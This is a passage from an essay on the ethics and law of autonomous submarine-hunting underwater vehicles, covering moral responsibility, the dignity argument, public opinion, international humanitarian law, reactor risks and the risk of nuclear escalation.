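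The premise about the commander is easier to doubt, since commanders have always used weapons that sometimes go astray. Sparrow defends it by comparing robots to child soldiers, who make decisions their commanders don't control but are too young to be fully responsible for them. He expects robots, similarly, to have too much autonomy for us to blame the commander but not enough for us to blame the robot.

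The robots Sparrow discusses are much more sophisticated than an unmanned underwater vehicle (UUV) that compares sounds with a target profile. They act on something like beliefs, desires and values, which they revise as they learn. He says existing "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons, and he counts torpedoes among the weapons with only very limited autonomy. He mentions Manta, a UUV the US Navy was then researching that would find and destroy enemy submarines autonomously, but he doesn't settle whether it would have the kind of autonomy his robots have.

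If a UUV sinks a neutral submarine because of a classifier error, the closest comparison is probably an artillery shell that lands in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts that the officer who orders the shelling is responsible, because the officer took that risk. He thinks it would be peculiar to treat a "smart" weapon the same way, since people expect smart weapons to be more reliable than shells. But it isn't peculiar for a weapon to be able to find targets and still sometimes pick the wrong ones. Sparrow also says that an autonomous weapon "could" attack something its commander didn't intend in some deeper sense than being unreliable, but he admits that this sense remains "somewhat mysterious", which makes it a weak basis for excusing the commander.

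By 2016 Sparrow himself suspected that the argument depended on a more demanding idea of autonomy than the usual definitions of these weapons require. He accepted that some of the weapons then in development would have no agency. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the journal that published his original article, goes further and argues that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

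### Blaming the people who launched it

Other critics accept that somebody must be responsible and try to say who. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks to the military chain of command, where several people at different levels can share responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing accept "blank check" responsibility in advance.

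The chain of command is the more convincing answer for a UUV. In the earlier example with a 2% false-alarm rate, the vehicle would usually destroy itself on a harmless contact. A commander who knew this and launched it into waters full of neutral submarines would have done something wrong before it attacked anything. If nobody had measured the false-alarm rate, launching it without finding out would also be reckless. In neither case does the commander need to have controlled the particular attack. An engineer who hid bad test results would share the blame, and so would an admiral who ignored them. (Whether a court could convict any of them is a separate, legal question.)

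A blank check, in which a minister accepts responsibility in advance for everything a weapon does, is less satisfactory. It gives the victims' relatives a named person to hold responsible, but it doesn't show that the minister did anything wrong. It might still be useful when a weapon kills the wrong people even though everyone involved took reasonable care.

Comparing autonomous weapons with mines helps their defenders less than comparing them with missiles. Sparrow thinks anti-personnel landmines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies, so he could condemn a roaming mine for the same reason. But a landmine may kill a soldier or a child years later, whereas the planners who wanted to lay CAPTOR mines in the North Atlantic meant to sink Soviet submarines and could hardly have denied responsibility for the crews' deaths.

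The responsibility gap, so far as it exists, can also arise with weapons that need human approval to fire. In the Patriot accident involving the British Tornado, the crew decided to fire, but the board of inquiry also found fault with the software's criteria and the crew's training. Sparrow makes a related point about fighter pilots whose displays use AI to label aircraft as friend or foe. If the label is wrong, it is unclear how much we can blame the pilot who trusted it.

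A more practical problem is that a kamikaze strike destroys the evidence along with the vehicle. Unless the UUV transmitted its sonar data first, investigators might never learn whether the classifier failed, somebody mislabelled a recording or the orders were too broad. An owner could keep copies of the software and orders, and perhaps have the vehicle release a small recording buoy before it attacks. But some navies want UUVs partly because they can deny having sent them. If a government sinks a submarine with an unmarked vehicle and denies it, the crew's families will not learn who killed their relatives or why. Sparrow's principle gives a strong reason to object to that, even if the vehicle has no more agency than a torpedo.

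### The dignity argument

The philosopher Peter Asaro and the human rights lawyer Christof Heyns are closely associated with a different objection, that a process that cannot grasp what killing is should not kill a person. One way to state it is:

1. Even in war, it is wrong to kill people unless somebody who understands what killing is has decided to kill them.
2. An autonomous weapon doesn't understand what killing is.
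3. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, nobody else has decided to kill the people there.
4. So it is wrong to let autonomous weapons kill people.

Torpedoes and artillery shells don't understand anything either, but this doesn't refute the argument, because the crew that fires a torpedo does understand and has chosen the target. The argument depends on whether the commander who launches an autonomous weapon has also decided to kill the people it later attacks.

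Sparrow considers a version of the argument based on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who thought that we must treat even our enemies in war as persons. His first thought is that when a robot decides to attack, the necessary relationship between two people is missing. But then he considers an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away and almost certainly doesn't know who is there. Somebody who lays a mine can't know whom it will kill, because that isn't settled yet. If these people can still respect their enemies in Nagel's sense, it is hard to see why a commander who launches a robot can't. Sparrow adds that the comparison might instead make us more uneasy about mines and long-range missiles. He also points out that the more people praise a weapon's ability to make complex decisions, the harder it is for them to claim that it merely carries out its commander's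 decisions.

Whether launching the weapon counts as a human decision to kill depends on the order. A commander who sends an uncrewed underwater vehicle to sink a submarine that the navy is tracking has decided to kill that crew, even if the vehicle steers itself. A commander who orders it to sink any submarine of a hostile class during the next three weeks has decided more generally that the crews of such submarines may be killed. That is still a decision by someone who understands killing, and a captain who fires a torpedo at a sonar contact doesn't know the sailors aboard as individuals either.

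A captain who orders an attack has a reason to kill the submarine's crew at that moment. An autonomous vehicle acts on a general order based on a judgement about the war at launch, and two weeks later the submarine may be heading home under a ceasefire. If the commander would no longer want the attack but can't call it off, it is odd to say that the decision to launch shows the crew any respect. That decision is therefore an adequate response to the dignity argument when the mission is short and the order is narrow, but it becomes less adequate the longer the vehicle is out of contact.

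On land, the dignity argument also has to be weighed against Arkin's claim that machines might eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. If he is right, requiring a person to make each decision would put civilians at greater risk, which would be hard to justify to them. This conflict is smaller in the deep ocean, where there are few civilians, so requiring a human decision there would mainly reduce military effectiveness.

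### A vessel with people inside

An "anti-materiel" weapon is meant to destroy equipment rather than kill people. The label seems to suit a UUV that hunts submarines, because its target profile describes the noise of pumps and propellers, not human beings. A defender could say that the dignity argument doesn't apply, because the weapon never selects a person.

The label "anti-materiel" is misleading about what such a weapon does, although it describes what the sensors detect. A navy that writes a target profile for nuclear-powered submarines knows that practically every vessel that matches it will have a crew (Russia's Poseidon is an exception), and that the crew will probably die. When HMS Conqueror sank the General Belgrano, 323 people died, but more than 700 survived because they could get off a ship on the surface. When explosions sank the Russian nuclear-powered submarine Kursk in 2000,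 all 118 people aboard died, including at least 23 who survived the explosions and waited in a rear compartment for a rescue that came too late. "Anti-materiel" would be a better name for an uncrewed underwater vehicle that attacked only other uncrewed vehicles.

Everyone involved can foresee that the crew won't all escape, even if the attacker's aim is to destroy the submarine and it would be just as satisfied if they did. The crew's status as lawful targets answers the complaint that they are innocent bystanders, but it does little to settle the arguments about responsibility and dignity, which are about how to treat people whom it is permissible to kill. Sparrow explicitly says that somebody must answer for the deaths of enemy combatants too.

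Neither an uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV) nor a human captain can see the people in a submerged submarine, but the captain knows what it is like to be one of them. Sparrow and Lucas think this shared experience has shaped the ethics of war at sea. They compare the duty to rescue even enemies to insurance, since the sea endangers everyone and all are safer if everyone helps. A UUV doesn't need rescuing and has no fellow feeling for the people it attacks. This difference is real but perhaps small at the moment of attack, because fellow feeling has not stopped submarine crews from torpedoing each other.

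Surrender is a more serious problem. A submerged crew has almost no way to surrender except by surfacing, and a crew that hasn't noticed the UUV has no reason to surface. Much the same is true when the undetected attacker is a crewed submarine. A navy could program its UUVs to ignore anything on the surface, as CAPTOR's designers reportedly intended for their mine. An enemy crew that wanted to surrender could then save itself by surfacing, if it knew about the rule. The rule would be fairly easy to implement, but it would also give every enemy submarine an easy way to escape.

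The rule wouldn't help a crew whose submarine was too badly damaged to surface. Sparrow thinks that in limited settings such as anti-submarine warfare, the main remaining obstacle to choosing targets correctly is the difficulty of recognising enemies who have surrendered or been disabled. A captain who heard flooding or a distress signal might hold fire, but a UUV would do so only if engineers had thought of that situation and trained the software to recognise it.

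### "The AI has no soul"

The unnamed researcher in the 2018 report said that AI "has no soul" and so is perfect for a mission such as sinking a nuclear-powered submarine. An obedient weapon has some appeal for a navy, because a UUV won't panic or turn back to save itself. It also won't attack out of revenge, as a person might.

Following a program is different from obeying an order. A commander who orders a crew to sink enemy submarines doesn't mean a whale that sounds like one, and the crew understands this without being told. An unmanned underwater vehicle does what its software and sensor readings lead it to do, whether or not the commander intended it.

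The researcher's remark is also in some tension with Sparrow's original argument, because it is hard to object strongly both that a vehicle obeys blindly and that nobody controls it. If the UUV does exactly what its commander intended, the commander is responsible for the result, and a UUV that makes its own choices is less obviously perfect for the job.

A navy can send a machine on a kamikaze strike without sacrificing anyone because the machine has no soul. Sparrow argues that a machine could bear blame only if it could suffer in a way that moved us to sympathy. We would then have to care about its destruction as we care about a soldier's death, and sending it to blow itself up would sacrifice somebody. A navy therefore cannot have a machine that is both answerable for its actions and morally expendable.

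As a claim about conscience, the remark describes the loss of a person who can refuse an order to attack because it is criminal, or question it because something seems wrong. But navies train their crews to obey, and the survey that Arkin cites, which found many troops unwilling to say they would report a comrade's crime, gives little reason to think conscience is a reliable safeguard. An unreliable safeguard may still be worth keeping if the attack it occasionally prevents would be a disaster.

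Even without a crew, officers and technicians could refuse to load a target profile or launch the vehicle, and so could the commanders who, according to the 2018 report, would still make the final decision. But if the last human decision comes before departure, people can object only to the mission in general, and nobody can later refuse to sink a submarine that is obviously going home.

Fewer people would also know what had happened. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that removing soldiers from the battlefield makes war crimes easier to hide from civilian leaders and the public. It also warns that, without careful safeguards, machines that replace troops could threaten representative government, because a tyrant could use them. A UUV is useless for controlling a city, so the concern about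 tyranny mostly doesn't apply, but the one about secrecy does. A crewed submarine that attacks a neutral vessel comes home with perhaps a hundred potential witnesses, whereas a UUV destroyed in its own attack leaves only the few people who prepared and launched it.

### What public opinion can prove

Sparrow has another version of the dignity argument, which doesn't depend on whether the commander or the machine made the decision. What counts as disrespect is partly a matter of convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead person no suffering, but it is wrong because it expresses contempt. Sparrow thinks most people feel that sending a robot to kill someone also expresses contempt, and that this revulsion is enough to justify seeking a ban. Defenders of autonomous weapons object that the victim dies in the same way whether a robot or a pilot fires the missile. Sparrow replies that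 the robot is part of the means of killing, so using it can be disrespectful even if the missile is identical.

This argument depends on what people actually think. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, report an online survey of 9,000 people that the polling company Ipsos carried out in January 2026. It covered 1,000 people each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. They asked respondents to rate how appropriate six military uses of AI were, on a scale from 1 to 7:

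| | Not lethal | Lethal |
|---|---|---|
| AI supports a decision | Analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes | Identifying possible targets for air strikes |
| A person remains involved | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Suggesting attack options during combat |
| AI acts by itself | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | A defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

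In every country, people rated the lethal uses lower on average than the non-lethal ones, and the fully autonomous lethal system lowest of all. But its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but the middle of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, which fits the British result.)

The researchers also tested what predicted support for the six uses taken together. Support was 0.45 points higher for each additional point of belief that AI benefits society, and 0.17 points higher for each additional point of willingness to use military force. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions barely predicted support. It did predict lower support for the fully autonomous lethal system in a follow-up analysis that the researchers had not registered in advance, but its standardised coefficient, which makes different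 predictors comparable, was −0.17, against 0.74 for belief in AI's benefits.

People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some may think their country needs a dangerous technology because its rivals will have it, but a survey taken at a single time can't show whether this is why.

These results show unease about autonomous killing, but they don't look like the widespread revulsion that Sparrow's argument depends on. Only about 5% of the variation in overall support was between countries, so people disagreed mostly with others in their own country. That makes it harder to claim a shared convention against these weapons, even within one nation.

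The survey doesn't directly test Sparrow's claim, however. The researchers described a defensive system, and people might be more hostile to a weapon that hunts for targets far from home. They didn't ask about submarines or whether death by machine is disrespectful. A respondent could consider such a weapon appropriate for national defence and still find it degrading to its victims. An average near the middle of the scale can also hide a large minority who strongly object. And the sample leaves out several countries where these weapons matter most, including Russia, Ukraine and Israel.

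Public opinion is direct evidence only for the argument from convention. It can't settle whether a commander is responsible for what a UUV does, or whether a launch order counts as a decision to kill a particular crew, because most people could be wrong about both. If people get used to AI in everyday life and come to accept autonomous weapons, the argument from convention will lose its force, even though the weapons would kill people in the same way as before.

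## Would such a strike be lawful?

An attack on a warship raises two separate legal questions. The first is whether the attacking state was entitled to use force at all, which depends mainly on the United Nations Charter of 1945. The second is whether it followed international humanitarian law, which binds both sides in an armed conflict regardless of who started it.

A strike can hit a lawful target even if the wider use of force is unlawful. On 4 March 2026 the American attack submarine USS Charlotte torpedoed an Iranian frigate, the IRIS Dena, about 20 nautical miles (37 km) off Sri Lanka, and at least 87 people died. The law professor Marko Milanovic, quoted in The Nightly's *US submarine torpedo attack on warship 'didn't violate international law'*, called the wider attacks on Iran "a clear violation of the UN charter" but the frigate "a clear military target".

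### In peacetime

Outside an armed conflict, sinking another state's submarine is almost always illegal. The UN Charter prohibits states from using force against each other, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. Neither exception depends on how the attacker chose the target. A state that sends an uncrewed underwater vehicle to attack submarines is using force, and it can't excuse itself by saying that software chose the target.

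*From technology to law*, an article on the legal status of sea drones, notes that violence against a warship can amount to an armed attack, which would allow the ship's state to respond in self-defence. In a 2003 judgment, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, did not rule out that mining a single military vessel could be enough.

A state has somewhat more freedom in its own territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from its coast. Foreign submarines passing through must surface and show their flag. But the normal response to one that stays submerged is to tell it to leave, which a UUV that can only explode cannot do.

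The law also limits where navies can place such weapons before a war. *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems* (Nasu and Letts, 2020) explains that ships have a right of passage through other states' territorial seas, but torpedoes and mines don't. Liang's team suggested leaving a vehicle on the seabed until a war began. Leaving it in another state's territorial sea without permission would violate that state's sovereignty, even if the vehicle never attacked. On the high seas, its owner would still have to show due regard for other states' interests.

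### An enemy submarine in wartime

Once two states are in an armed conflict, each may treat the other's warships as military objectives and sink them without warning anywhere outside neutral waters. Just Security's *Sinking Iran's Frigate IRIS Dena and the Law of Naval Warfare* applies these rules to the Dena, which was sailing home from a naval exercise and a ceremonial fleet review in India. Iran protested that the ship was unarmed, but a warship need not be armed or fighting to be a lawful target. Kraska (2026) reached the same conclusion in *The US Submarine Attack on the IRIS Dena Complied with the Law*. Kraska works for the US Naval War College, but Milanovic, who thinks the war itself was illegal, agreed that the ship was a lawful target.

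The same reasoning covers a nuclear-powered submarine. No rule of humanitarian law gives ballistic-missile submarines special protection, however dangerous it might be to sink one. The legal difficulty is therefore how a UUV attacks. Three rules matter most, all of which bind states and people. Software can compare a sound with a target profile, but a person must already have judged that anything matching the profile may lawfully be destroyed.

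### Distinction

Attackers must direct their attacks only at military objectives and must not use a weapon that they cannot direct at one. Nasu and Letts give the example of autonomous vehicles watching a shipping lane that both civilian vessels and enemy warships use. Using the vehicles there would be unlawful if they could not confine their attacks to legitimate targets.

The law sets no maximum false-alarm rate. Mistaking wrecks for submarines hardly matters legally, but the same error rate could make the weapon indiscriminate if some of the false targets were fishing boats or neutral submarines. A navy therefore needs to know which errors its classifier makes, and in which waters, before a commander can lawfully rely on it.

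For a UUV out of contact, engineers make part of this judgement when they write the target profile, and a commander makes the rest when choosing the mission's area and length. In a remote area where intelligence shows only enemy submarines, the commander may have good grounds for treating any submarine as hostile, but loses those grounds if a neutral submarine arrives a week later.

### Proportionality

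An attack on a military objective is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians and their property is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Klare (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*, doubts that a robot could make this comparison when snipers fire from a tenement building with civilians inside. A strike in the deep ocean is very different because civilians are unlikely to be nearby.

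The calculation is simpler still because the law of naval warfare is "platform-based". As Just Security explains, if a ship is a lawful target, the attacker doesn't have to count harm to anyone in its crew, even civilians. The attacker therefore has to consider only harm outside the submarine, such as to a merchant ship passing overhead, an undersea cable or people whom radiation might reach.

A commander could estimate this before launch and would often be right to expect almost no civilian harm. But the estimate applies only to the area it was made for, so it would not cover a vehicle that searched open ocean and then followed a submarine into a busy strait. The military advantage can also shrink, for instance if the enemy has already agreed to stop fighting.

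### Precautions in attack

Attackers must do what is feasible to check their targets and reduce civilian harm. This includes choosing another weapon or tactic if a reasonable one would put fewer civilians at risk. Under the US Navy's handbook on the law of naval operations, commanders make these judgments using the facts "known or reasonably available" to them. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that expands the Geneva Conventions, also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective.

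Nobody can cancel an attack by a UUV that is out of contact. Whether that matters legally depends on when the attack begins and ends. On one view, the attack is the launch, and the commander has complied with the law if the decision to launch was careful. Most people think about an ordinary torpedo this way. On another view, the attack lasts until the explosion, and so do the attacker's duties, so the commander must separately justify choosing a weapon that nobody can recall.

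No court appears to have settled this for a weapon that searches for weeks. The longer the mission, the harder it is to defend treating the weapon like a torpedo, or to excuse a strike on the grounds that the ship surrendered only after launch. The better reading of the law is that a longer mission requires tighter limits at launch.

| What changes after launch | Legal effect | What a silent UUV could do |
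|---|---|---|
| A ceasefire begins | An attack would break it and might be an illegal use of force | Stop on a date set before launch |
| The enemy submarine enters neutral waters | Nobody may attack it there | Hold fire inside stored boundaries, if its navigation is accurate |
| A neutral submarine enters the area | It is not a military objective | Ignore it, if its sound is distinctive and the software has a recording |
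| The enemy crew surfaces to surrender | Attackers must spare a crew that clearly surrenders | Ignore everything on the surface |
| A merchant ship passes overhead | Somebody should reconsider the risk to civilians | Delay the explosion, if it can detect the ship |

A small change in the target's position can determine whether a strike is lawful. The Dena sank about 20 nautical miles from Sri Lanka. University of Western Australia's *US sank an Iranian warship and didn't rescue survivors* points out that the same attack within 12 nautical miles of the coast would have been unlawful. A ship sailing straight towards the coast at 10 knots would cover those 8 nautical miles in 48 minutes. A submerged UUV has no GPS, so its owner would need to add a wide safety margin to any boundary.

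Ceasefires are harder to allow for, because a UUV that is out of contact can't be told about one. States had a similar problem with sailing ships. The treaty that ended the War of 1812 between Britain and the United States allowed 12 to 120 days, depending on the region, for the news to reach ships at sea, and each side had to return vessels it captured after that. Modern governments could negotiate a similar delay for UUVs, but they would have to admit that the vehicles were there, and a submarine destroyed after the deadline could not be returned.

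### Torpedo, mine or vessel?

The most relevant treaty on particular weapons is more than a century old. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 followed the Russo-Japanese War, in which both sides' mines had threatened merchant shipping. Its first article contains three prohibitions:

- Unanchored contact mines must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them.
- Anchored contact mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose.
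- States must not use torpedoes "which do not become harmless when they have missed their mark", in the US State Department's published translation.

The treaty has serious gaps. Russia did not sign it, though China has been a party since 1917, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a 2014 article by the lawyer Steven Haines, finds that the treaty has never strictly applied in any war and covers only mines that explode on contact. Haines still concludes that it has shaped customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states follow them as a matter of legal duty.

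Nasu and Letts think that an autonomous vehicle built for a single use would probably count as a torpedo, but a recoverable one would not. If a kamikaze UUV counts as a torpedo, it must become harmless after missing. An ordinary torpedo's run clearly ends when it runs out of fuel, which happens soon. But a UUV that loses one submarine can spend another week looking for the next, and Nasu and Letts leave open when it would count as having missed. A sensible answer would be that the run ends when the vehicle leaves its assigned area or reaches its time limit, and that it must then disarm itself or sink.

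If the UUV mostly waits on the seabed, it looks more like a mine. *From technology to law* recommends extending the one-hour rule for drifting mines to uncrewed drones, so that a fully autonomous one would disarm within an hour of losing contact with headquarters. This is not existing law, but adopting it would practically rule out a submarine-hunting UUV, which may be designed to stay silent for days. An anchored mine can lawfully stay dangerous for months. The proposal is much stricter for the UUV, presumably because it can move. States that lay mines must also record where they are and, when they can, warn shipping about the danger zone, which would make it harder to surprise a submarine.

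A navy might prefer to call its UUV a warship, since warships have rights of passage and may carry out attacks in their own right. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, carries that state's marks, has a commissioned officer in command and has a crew under military discipline. *From technology to law* argues that the crew must be aboard. The US Navy's handbook and the *Newport Manual*, a guide to the law of naval warfare that the US Naval War College publishes, both allow the commander and crew to be elsewhere.

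Even on the American view, a kamikaze UUV probably isn't a warship. According to the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025), the manual treats the expendable, explosive-laden craft that Russia and Ukraine steer into their targets as weapons. *From technology to law* objects that the treaty's definition of a warship doesn't mention expendability, but it also concludes that such craft aren't warships, because nobody is aboard.

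The torpedo rule is the closest fit for a vehicle built only to explode. The vehicles in the 2018 report on Chinese submarines are harder to classify, because they would normally return to base but could also carry out a one-way attack. It would be odd if such a vehicle changed from a ship into a torpedo when it received the order to destroy itself. Distinction, proportionality and precautions still apply, whatever label a state chooses.

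### Reviewing the weapon before use

States that have joined Additional Protocol I must review every new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy, and Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of autonomous ones.

Reviewers would be unlikely to reject a submarine-hunting UUV outright, because it has at least one plausible lawful use, in remote wartime waters where only enemy submarines are nearby. They could do more good by limiting where and for how long commanders may use it, and they need test results from similar waters to set those limits.

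A software update can make the review out of date. A navy might test a UUV with one library of submarine sounds and load another a year later, which could change what it attacks even though the hardware is the same. The safest approach would be to treat a major update as a new weapon, but the protocol doesn't specify when a change is big enough for that. States also have no duty to publish their reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether a review was careful or just a formality.

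### Searching for survivors

The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 requires the parties to a conflict to take "all possible measures" after each engagement to search for the shipwrecked and wounded, including enemies. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, told Newsday that the attack on the Dena might have been lawful but that what happened afterwards was "another matter".

The duty has limits, because a submarine has little room for survivors and surfacing or using the radio may put it in danger. Under the US Navy's handbook, a crew that can't safely help should report the survivors' location at the first opportunity. The Dena had sent a distress call, and Sri Lankan rescuers saved 32 people. Just Security concluded that the Americans had not breached their duty even if they didn't call for help themselves, because they almost certainly knew that a rescue was under way.

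A submarine that sinks while submerged may have no chance to call for help, and the owner of a silent UUV may not know that an attack has happened. Excusing the owner on the ground that no measures were possible would reward a navy for building a weapon that leaves it ignorant. Stealth is also a weaker excuse than usual, since after the explosion there is no attacking submarine to protect. The UUV could release an emergency beacon, as Sparrow and Lucas suggest, set to broadcast the position some hours later. Other vehicles nearby might be a reason for a longer delay, but wanting to deny the attack would be a poor reason for leaving out the beacon.

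### The reactor

Additional Protocol I gives special protection to dams, dykes and "nuclear electrical generating stations". States must not attack them, even when they are military objectives, if the attack could release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. The list is closed, and a submarine is not a power station, although its reactor produces electricity for the crew, so the protection almost certainly doesn't cover it. A floating power station such as Russia's Akademik Lomonosov, which supplies an Arctic town, would be a much harder case.

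The protocol separately prohibits methods of war that attackers intend or can expect to cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the natural environment. The damage must meet all three conditions, and the negotiators generally understood "long-term" to mean decades. The United States and India, which both operate nuclear-powered submarines, have not joined the protocol. Every state, whether or not it has joined the protocol, would have to include radiation that could harm civilians in the proportionality test.

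The best measurements of how a sunken reactor behaves come from the Komsomolets, a Soviet nuclear-powered submarine. It sank in the Norwegian Sea in April 1989 after a fire, and 42 of its crew died. The wreck lies about 1,700 metres down, and Norway's radiation authority has monitored the site every year since 1990. The authority's latest summary, DSA (2024), estimates that the reactor still holds about 3 petabecquerels of radioactivity, or 3 million billion atomic decays per second.

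The reactor is leaking. In 2019 researchers used a remotely operated vehicle to measure radiation in the water by the wreck and found up to 100 becquerels per litre, about 800,000 times the normal level for that sea. DW's *Sunken Soviet submarine leaks radiation* quotes one of them calling the result not "alarmingly high" and comparing it with Norway's limit for food after the Chernobyl accident, 600 becquerels per kilogram. The comparison is rough because one figure is for seawater and the other for food.

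The contamination, however, fell sharply within a few metres. ScienceAlert's *Sunken Soviet Submarine Is Leaking Radioactive Material in the Ocean* reports that sponges and corals on the wreck contained slightly more radioactive caesium than usual but showed no obvious damage. The Barents Observer quotes the Norwegian finding of little sign of build-up after more than 30 years of leaks. The damage is long-term, but on this evidence it is neither widespread nor severe.

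An attack could do more harm than the fire on the Komsomolets did. Its crew shut down the reactor early in the accident, whereas a warhead exploding beside a reactor compartment might break it open. The explosions that sank the Kursk did not cause a significant leak, but they were in the bow, well away from the reactors. The targeted submarine may also carry nuclear weapons. In 1994 a Russian expedition found plutonium leaking from one of the two nuclear torpedoes on the Komsomolets, as Physics World reports, and the Russians sealed the hull around them.

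The submarine's location probably matters most. A harbour with an area of 2 square kilometres and a depth of 10 metres holds 20 billion litres of water. If just 1% of the radioactivity left in the Komsomolets dissolved evenly in it, every litre would contain 1,500 becquerels, fifteen times the highest reading beside the wreck. Tides would dilute the radioactivity, and some of it would settle in the mud. But a reactor that had been running until the attack would contain far more, including short-lived isotopes that have already decayed in the Komsomolets. People live and work around harbours, so a commander planning an attack on a nuclear-powered submarine in port would have to give serious weight to the risk of a release from the reactor.

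### Who is legally responsible for a mistake?

If a UUV sinks a neutral submarine by mistake, the state that sent it is the easiest party to hold responsible. A state answers for what its armed forces do, without proof that a particular officer had a guilty mind. States may still dispute whether a reasonable mistake breaks the law. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed when its warship shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, but it did not admit liability.

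Convicting a person is harder. *Warfare* notes that software can't have the guilty mind that criminal law requires, though the person who activated the weapon might. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, prosecutors generally must show that the accused meant to cause the result or knew it would occur in the ordinary course of events. A commander who ordered a UUV to sink neutral ships would meet that test, but one who launched it knowing there was some chance of hitting a neutral submarine might only have been reckless. International judges have sometimes accepted recklessness as enough for unlawful attacks on civilians. In any case, the United States, Russia, China and India are not members of the International Criminal Court.

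Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. This doctrine is hard to apply to a UUV, because a machine is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. It could still apply if a subordinate deliberately loaded an unlawful target profile and the commander knew. An engineer who falsified test results might be easier to prosecute under national law, for fraud or a breach of military duty, than for a war crime.

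Any of these cases could fail for lack of proof, since a kamikaze strike destroys much of the evidence. Investigators would first have to show that a UUV sank the submarine, then who sent it and what its orders and software were. The wreck might lie several kilometres down, and the attacking navy would hold most of the records.

Even good physical evidence may not be enough to prove which state was responsible for an attack. In 1988 a mine badly damaged an American frigate, the USS Samuel B. Roberts, in the Persian Gulf, and the US Navy found mines nearby with serial numbers matching those on other Iranian mines. In 2003 the International Court of Justice called the evidence that Iran was responsible "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

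The International Court of Justice has once held a state responsible without determining who laid the mines. After mines damaged two British destroyers off Albania in 1946, the court found that Albania must have known about them, since they were in its own waters, and should have warned the ships. No state watches the high seas the way a coastal state watches its own waters, so this reasoning would be little help to a government that lost a submarine in mid-ocean.

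## Could such a strike lead to nuclear war?

A government that lost a submarine in mid-ocean would have to decide how to respond long before any court worked out who had sunk it. If the submarine carried nuclear missiles, the response could kill far more people than the strike did. As far as outsiders know, nobody has ever sunk a nuclear power's ballistic-missile submarine in an attack, so the evidence has to come from deterrence theory, past accidents and near misses, and wargames.

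### Why ballistic-missile submarines matter so much

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that a nuclear attack would bring a nuclear reply. An attacker knows where the enemy's missile silos and bomber bases are, and could hope to destroy many of them in a surprise attack, but it doesn't know where submerged submarines are. One American Ohio-class submarine can carry 20 missiles, each with several warheads, so an attacker that missed one submarine might lose its largest cities.

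Some countries depend on these submarines more than others. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) counts about 14 in the United States, 16 in Russia, at least seven in China, and four each in Britain and France. The United States and Russia also have hundreds of missiles on land, so losing one submarine would leave most of their nuclear forces intact. Britain has no other nuclear weapons and usually has only one or two of these submarines at sea.

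Missile submarines also give leaders time. A government that can retaliate tomorrow doesn't have to launch today because a radar operator has reported incoming missiles. In 1985 the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, defined a weapon as destabilising if it would add to the incentives to start a nuclear attack in a crisis, particularly before leaders could gather reliable information. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, quote this definition and warn that autonomous weapons will open up new ways to threaten ballistic-missile submarines. (Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and they favour a ban.)

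### Hitting the wrong submarine

The most direct route to escalation starts with a mistake in a conventional war:

1. A navy launches UUVs to sink enemy attack submarines. It has no plan to touch the enemy's nuclear forces.
2. The software on one vehicle mistakes a ballistic-missile submarine for an attack submarine, and the vehicle sinks it.
3. The submarine's government learns of the loss. It can't inspect the target profile, so it doesn't know that the attack was a mistake.
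4. It suspects that the enemy has begun to destroy its nuclear missiles, perhaps to prepare for a nuclear attack.
5. It puts its remaining nuclear forces on alert, issues threats or uses a nuclear weapon, and the enemy responds in turn.

The mistake is plausible. In the earlier example, the software identified a submarine's type correctly nine times out of ten, but one in 28 of the submarines it labeled attack submarines still carried ballistic missiles.

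The suspicion is plausible too. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), a commentary by Burgess Laird for the American research institute RAND, describes a similar misunderstanding on land. In his scenario, NATO uses swarms of autonomous weapons against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic, to help expel a Russian invasion force. Russia's nuclear forces rely on the same networks, so Russian leaders could conclude that NATO is trying to disarm them. A government would also have reason to suspect this under water, because in 1986 the US Navy published a strategy that included attacks on Soviet ballistic-missile submarines during a conventional war.

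A nuclear response is much less certain. A country that has lost one submarine out of a dozen can still retaliate against a nuclear attack, so it would risk a great deal for little gain by using a nuclear weapon first. It might accept an explanation over a hotline that the software had made a mistake, although an enemy would be hard to convince during a war.

Hitting the right submarine carries some of the same risk. Attack submarines often protect ballistic-missile submarines, so a navy that lost several of them might think the enemy was preparing to attack the missile submarines.

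### Using the missiles before losing them

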